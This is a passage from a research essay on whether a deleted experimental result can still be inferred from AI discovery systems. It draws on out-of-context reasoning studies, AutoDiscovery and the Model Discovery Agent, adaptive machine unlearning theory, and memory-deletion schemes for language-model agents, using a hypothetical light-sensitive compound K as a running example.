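A model may infer a city from distances by a shortcut rather than a long calculation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) reran the city and function tasks on Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights. They found fine-tuning often did little more than add a nearly constant vector to the model's activations. The vector steered the model towards a concept it already had. Once the code name was correctly linked to "Tokyo", the model could use everything it knew about Tokyo.

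They confirmed this by training such a vector directly, without changing the model's weights, and adding it wherever the code name appeared. The model could then answer the new questions at least as well as the fine-tuned model. The vectors learned for the same function differed considerably between training runs, so an engineer could not detect the inference by looking for one particular vector.

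This explanation makes K's result look easier to infer than a discovery that needs a new idea. Any good chemistry model already has a concept of compounds that break down in light, so evidence about K's structure and related compounds would only have to connect K with that concept. If K broke down by a mechanism unknown to chemistry, the model would have no existing concept to connect it with.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. When Wang, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of Gemma 3, the model almost completely failed to answer new questions about the cities and functions. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer worked for functions and sometimes for cities, perhaps because the model had less capacity to memorise the examples.

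Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, taught GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini about three invented chatbots. One answered in German, one gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and one used words beginning with vowels. They then showed the models sample replies and asked which chatbot had written them. Only GPT-4o succeeded, and only with the German-speaking chatbot. Reading the vowel chatbot's replies made GPT-4o less likely to name the right chatbot.

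Larger models did better in both direct comparisons, but newer models did not clearly beat older ones. The studies' tasks and training methods differed too much to establish a trend, and all the models tested are well behind today's leading systems.

### Arbitrary and predictable facts

Filtering and inference mostly concern different kinds of fact, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theory of hallucination separates arbitrary facts from systematic ones. The year *The Shining* was published is arbitrary, because no rule implies 1977. The fact that 2.3 is less than 8.7 is systematic, and a model can work it out without having seen it. Filtering therefore protects arbitrary facts better than systematic ones.

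Most scientific findings are somewhere in between. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. Given the data, each has a probability of being true between a lower limit α and an upper limit β. A model that proposes statements from the frontier will produce some discoveries and some errors. If the average probability of its proposals is γ, the expected ratio of discoveries to errors is

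γ / (1 − γ).

Proposals with a 0.18 probability of being true, like K's breakdown, would produce about 4.6 errors for every discovery. After three relatives have broken down, the probability is 0.80, and proposals with that probability would produce four discoveries for every error.

How often a model ventures into unseen territory depends on its monofact rate, μ. This is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents. If many facts have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. For a well-calibrated model and a large dataset, the probability D that a generated statement is a discovery satisfies approximately

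α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ,

where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, between 1.2% and 10% of the model's statements would be discoveries.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models on data with different monofact rates. The models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given activity. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Higher monofact rates led to more discoveries in both model families tested, and the variety of the training data did not explain the effect. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

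A laboratory's own data would have a high monofact rate because many experiments appear in it only once. A model trained on that data should therefore be unusually likely to propose results it has never seen, including ones its operators have deleted.

### Models whose knowledge stops at a date

Models trained only on old text offer a natural test of rediscovery, because their training data contains no later findings. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights, released in April 2026 and trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the project's larger question is whether such a model can anticipate later discoveries. One proposed test is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity.

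A smaller project gave an old-text model the evidence. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then trained further to reason about observations that contradict the physics of its time, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation. However, its developer chose the observations knowing which ones had mattered, which gave the model a large part of the discovery.

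Later knowledge can also leak into these models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with questions about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff suggests a leak. Even a correct answer about an earlier event might come from a modern account accidentally included in the training data. A later review article that mentioned K's result could contaminate a laboratory's retrained reference in the same way.

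It is easy to mistake an ordinary modern model's recall for discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion weights pairs of rival explanations, drawn from three episodes in the history of science and two invented cases, and asked it to pick the one in each pair that reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names, but only 48% when the researchers disguised them, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy on relativity stayed at 100% because it could recognise the formula whatever the names.

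### Knowing what to ask

An experimental result is often much easier to predict once someone asks the right question. Suppose K is one of 1,000 untested compounds that all look equally likely to break down in sunlight. Picking out K takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while learning whether K breaks down provides at most 1 bit. A chemist who asks about K by name has already supplied most of the information. The model can't single out K by itself while it gives all 1,000 compounds the same probability, but it can if three related compounds have broken down and it now gives K a probability of 0.80.

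The details of the result are harder to infer. Theory might predict that K breaks down within hours, but the exact half-life of 37 minutes is closer to an arbitrary fact. Deleting or excluding the measurement could protect that number well, even if the model still predicts the breakdown. Deletion may therefore help a great deal if the danger lies in the exact conditions or quantities, but it achieves little if the danger lies in the general fact that such compounds break down and the published data already imply this.

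A laboratory can measure the difference with its retrained references before it tries to delete anything. It would first ask them which compounds in a large set are most likely to break down, then ask about K by name, and finally ask about K with the relevant papers in the prompt. If the references pick out K in the first test, deleting K's record will not prevent a model from inferring the idea. If they succeed only in the last test, the laboratory would gain more from controlling what the model can look up than from deleting the record.

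## Traces in the records of AI discovery systems

The models in the experiments so far learned a fact and then answered questions about it. A discovery system also uses what it learns to choose its next experiment. Deleting a result from such a system leaves the later experiments in place, including some that the system would never have run without that result.

### A result in AutoDiscovery

AutoDiscovery is a program that searches a dataset for surprising hypotheses. It proposes a hypothesis in words, runs code to test it on the data, and uses a language model to rate how likely the hypothesis is to be true, both with and without the test result. The ratings use a five-step scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the program converts repeated ratings into an average between 0 and 1. A change of at least 0.3 in this average counts as a surprise, and the program searches more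 around hypotheses that produced surprises.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes the original version, which compared every result with the language model's unchanged beliefs. If K's breakdown was a surprise, a breakdown in each of its relatives could count as another surprise, even though K's result had already made it more likely. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) asked experts how common this was. The experts judged that earlier discoveries were informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

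Agarwal and colleagues therefore gave the program a memory that stores each tested hypothesis with the probability the model assigned it after the test. For each new hypothesis, the program retrieves the 25 most similar entries and adds them to the prompt. In runs of 200 hypotheses, this reduced the average number of surprises from 85.1 to 53.3. The retrieved results removed 53.5% of the original surprises, but they sometimes misled the model and created new ones equal to about 16% of the original number.

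The program then discards any untested hypothesis whose probability changes by more than 0.2 given the retrieved results, since those results probably imply the answer. From the rest, it picks the hypothesis least similar to those it has tested. Agarwal and colleagues measured surprise against the updated beliefs and found that, with duplicates also removed, runs of 500 experiments produced about 41 more surprises than the original search, a gain of 31%.

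K's result would raise the probability for each of its five relatives from 0.26 to 0.50. Because this is a change of 0.24, the filter would discard all five and the program would search elsewhere. The original search would favor them, so the same finding could leave a cluster of tests in the original program's log and a gap in the filtered program's log.

The language model's weights do not change, and K's result reaches it only through the prompt, so deleting K's entry should return the relatives to about 0.26. The model's heavy reliance on its prompt helps make the deletion effective. When researchers gave a model with a strong prior belief 25 facts for a hypothesis and 25 against, the probability it gave the hypothesis dropped to 0.51, whereas the explicit Bayesian calculation in *AutoDiscovery* gave 0.74. But deleting K's entry does not change which other hypotheses the program has tested.

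### A result in the Model Discovery Agent

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that looks for equations instead of single statements. The program keeps a pool of candidate equations and weights them by Bayes' rule. When a result arrives, it first checks how well its best equation predicted that result, then adds the result to the dataset and recalculates the weights. If the prediction was poor, it prompts a language model for new equations, giving it the data and, where available, the errors of the current pool. It may also drop equations with low weights. Finally, it chooses the experiment for which the remaining equations' predictions differ most.

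In the chemistry benchmark, the program had to learn how a reaction's rate depends on seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. It started with three measurements and chose 22 more. Its average prediction error was much lower than that of the other methods for the same number of experiments. On one unusual rate law, however, its error after 15 experiments was 0.115, above the passing threshold of 0.05, while the main rival's was 0.018. The program also predicted better than the other methods on simulated diabetes patients and simulated neurons.

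If the laboratory had used this program to study K, deleting K's row from the dataset would undo only some of its effects.

| Effect of K's result | State after the row is deleted |
|---|---|
| Changed weights of the equations | Corrected once the program refits every equation to the remaining data |
| New equations in the pool | Still there |
| Equations dropped from the pool | Still missing |
| Limits on an equation's parameters | Still as the language model set them after seeing the data |
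| Saved calculations | Still include K until someone clears them |
| Later experiments | Still in the dataset |

The saved calculations are easy to overlook. In the neuron experiments, the program saves time by keeping a weighted set of parameter values and a list of the experiments it has already used. On the next update, it processes only experiments not on the list. Murphy's procedure does not check whether any experiments have been removed, so K's result would still affect the parameters, and its identification number would stay on the list. Clearing the saved calculations would fix both problems.

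The pool is harder to restore. Suppose K's breakdown led the language model to propose an equation with a term for light damage. After the deletion, the equation might get a low weight, but anyone could still read it. If none of the remaining data supported such a term, its presence would suggest that some other result had prompted it. Murphy also warns that setting an equation's parameter limits after seeing the data can inflate its score, so an equation fitted to K's result could keep an advantage after the result is deleted. To restore the pool properly, the laboratory would have to go back to the state before K's test and rerun the program from there.

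### The list of tests as a clue

The program's choice of experiments approximates a standard rule,

χ* = argmax I(M; Y_χ | D).

Here M is the unknown correct equation, Y_χ is the outcome of experiment χ, and D is the data so far. The rule picks the experiment whose outcome would give the most information, in bits, about which equation is correct.

With the earlier figures for K, testing one relative before anyone tests K provides about 0.10 bits of information about whether the compounds share the weak bond H. If K breaks down, the probability of H becomes 50% and the same test provides 0.28 bits. If K is stable, the test provides only 0.01 bits. Suppose that every other available experiment provides 0.2 bits and that the laboratory tests compounds in batches of five. The relatives will then make up the next batch only if K broke down.

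Even if an engineer deleted K's name, K's result and the outcomes of all five later tests, a chemist who knew the selection rule could still infer K's result from the list of the five compounds. The list would also help the chemist identify K, because K is the only member of the family missing from it.

Real laboratories are less predictable. Suppose this one tests the whole family with probability 0.9 after K breaks down, and 0.05 otherwise. The list of tests then has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of a breakdown, which raises the probability of a breakdown from 0.18 to 0.80. Now suppose the chemist also learns that all five relatives were stable. Those results alone would lower the probability to about 0.10, but the decision to run the tests is still evidence of a breakdown, and taking both into account gives 0.67.

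### When later data depend on the deleted result

Research on unlearning has a formal version of this problem. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, studied what happens when people ask for deletions because of what a model has revealed. They call a sequence of requests nonadaptive if it is independent of everything the model's owner publishes, and adaptive if each request may depend on earlier outputs. Their guarantee requires that, for every set E of possible models,

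Pr[unlearned model ∈ E] ≤ e^α · Pr[retrained model ∈ E] + β.

When α and β are small, deletion is hardly more likely than retraining to produce any given kind of model. The guarantee must hold with probability at least 1 − γ over the possible requests.

Gupta and colleagues showed that a guarantee proved for nonadaptive deletion requests can fail for adaptive ones. They demonstrated this on SISA, a popular method that splits the data among several models so that a deletion requires retraining only some of them. As a remedy, they proposed publishing outputs in a way that reveals little about the random choices made in training. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) note in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that nonadaptive definitions remain popular.

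Chourasia and Shah (2023) argue in *Forget Unlearning* that even perfect retraining can leak a deleted record. In their example, the "model" is just the sum of the numbers in a dataset. One dataset, {−2, −1, 2}, sums to −1, and the other, {−2, 1, 2}, sums to 1. Users see the sum and delete all the negative numbers if it is negative, or all the positive numbers otherwise. The first dataset becomes {2} and the second becomes {−2}.

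Someone who knows how the users behave and sees only the final sum can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1, even though retraining on the remaining data would give exactly the same sum. This is possible because the users' choice of which other numbers to delete depended on the deleted number. Chourasia and Shah prove that this can happen even with an algorithm that meets the adaptive guarantee perfectly. In their construction, a single model released after the tenth request reveals the deleted record with a probability of at least 99%.

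They therefore propose a stronger requirement,

R_q(model after deletion ‖ π(D₀ with the record replaced)) ≤ ε.

R_q is the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence with an adjustable setting q. D₀ is the original dataset, and π is any process that never receives the deleted record or any request that the record influenced. π replaces the model retrained on the remaining data as the point of comparison. Chourasia and Shah also forbid hidden stored states that depend on the data, because such states can leak a little with every release until they have revealed everything. The saved calculations in the *Model Discovery Agent* would be such a state.

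Neither paper applies these results to experiments that an AI system chooses, so using them for K goes beyond what the papers prove. The definitions come close to covering this case, since Gupta and colleagues allow requests to add data as well as delete it. But their requests come from an outside person who sees only what the owner publishes. A discovery system can use its entire internal state to choose an experiment, and the outcome then comes from nature.

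If the extension holds, it gives a formal reason to exclude from the reference both K's result and the tests it prompted.

The stronger requirement also has a drawback that would be especially serious for science. Chourasia and Shah prove that protecting deleted records against adaptive requests requires protecting the remaining ones too, meaning that no single record may noticeably change the model. If nonadaptive deletion leaks at most 0.1 on their scale and each model reveals at most 0.05 about any one remaining record, the bound after ten published models is 0.1 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.6. A discovery system is meant to change course after a single surprising measurement, so if no result could noticeably affect its next step, deleting from it would be safer but it would be much less useful for science.

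### Keeping a store consistent

An external store of written facts at least lets an engineer see and change individual entries. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ERASE, a method for keeping such a store up to date as new documents arrive. ERASE first retrieves the stored facts most similar to the new document. A language model then classifies each fact as supported, contradicted or unaffected by the document. The model rewrites each contradicted fact if it can and otherwise marks it false, then adds the document's own facts to the store.

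ERASE answered questions about changing news and conversations 6 to 13 percentage points more accurately than a system that only added new documents to the store. The gain disappeared when an update required an inference, such as recording that Jane is no longer Bob's co-worker after Bob changes jobs. ERASE with Llama 3 was right on 26.5% of the questions whose answer had changed once in this way, compared with 26.4% for a version that stored facts but never edited old ones. Li and colleagues analysed 30 errors on the news questions and found that the most common cause was a failure to retrieve the facts that needed changing.

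This matters for the laboratory because a search for entries that resemble K's report would probably miss a plan that cites the weak bond without naming K. ERASE is also poorly suited to hiding facts, because it is a method for correcting them. Each entry has a history of when it was true and when it was false, and an entry marked false still contains the old claim. If ERASE were applied to K, the store would mark the result as false but keep it, along with its original date.

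### Recording what depends on what

An engineer could avoid searching by similarity if the store recorded which entries came from which. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows such links from a withdrawn source to every summary, saved output and skill derived from it. The system takes them all out of use, then rebuilds those it can from the remaining sources. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available. MemoRepair left none, but that follows from its design if the recorded links are complete. After deletions, it restored only 22.4% of the potentially repairable items in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other.

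Deleted text may also survive in old files and backups. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, encrypt each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything in the language model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying one source's key makes all memories derived from that source unreadable. They planted 71 secrets in conversations and then had the system forget them. An attacker with every file and the current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had a separate key, and none with the linked keys.

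Useful memories also disappear. If a memory was written from f messages and the system deletes a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. Deleting 1% of messages therefore destroys about 4% of memories written from four messages. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, the same deletions destroyed 73% of the memories.

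*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) takes a less drastic approach and keeps a shared summary as long as at least one of its sources remains. A summary of the sunlight tests on K's whole family would therefore remain after K was deleted, and might still reflect K's result unless someone rewrote it.

All of these systems depend on good records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that summaries which discard detail can destroy the links that a deletion would need to follow. Even complete links between texts may miss the dependence that matters for K. Ameur and colleagues prove that nothing outside the deleted memories depends on the forgotten source, but they assume that sources are independent of one another. Their scheme treats a tool's output as a source with no parents, so a measurement of K's relative would probably be recorded that way too, even though K's result prompted it. *Eternal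 Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a similar gap in chat histories, where a system can track which messages shaped its own replies but may miss that two of the user's messages reveal the same city.

A laboratory could record why it ordered each test, separately from what each summary was based on. When it deletes K's result, it could then find the five tests and decide whether to keep them. But the links would also need protection, because five tests with the same deleted parent are as good a clue as the original list. Ameur and colleagues leave the links unencrypted and guarantee only that the contents are unreadable.

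A neural network's weights do not record which training example produced which belief, so even an imperfect set of links provides more information than the weights do. If the laboratory trains a model on its logs, even carefully kept links will not show which log entry produced which of the model's beliefs. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) argues that a fact must be removed from the model, its memory and its tools together, because an agent that has lost the fact from two of them may recover it from the third.

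### What nobody seems to have tested

No published study appears to have deleted a result from a running discovery system and then tested whether the system, or someone reading its records, could recover it. Agarwal and colleagues measured surprises, and Murphy measured prediction errors. The studies of agent memory deleted facts, but mainly from conversations and records of tool use, where the deleted fact had not determined which experiments came next. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that unlearning is far less understood for systems that make a series of decisions than for ordinary trained models. Its results concern a dataset collected in advance, so they do not address how deleted data affects later choices. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) lists as an open question how reliably dependencies can be followed after a deletion.

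The chemistry benchmark would be a practical place to start, because its reactions are simulated and a run takes only 25 experiments. Researchers could delete one influential result halfway through a run and compare the altered program with two sets of references. One set would keep the later experiments, and the other would restart from just before the deleted result. Researchers could also have a separate model predict the deleted result from only the list of later experiments, without their outcomes. Comparing its success rate with its rate on lists from the restarted runs would measure how much the choice of experiments reveals about the deleted result.
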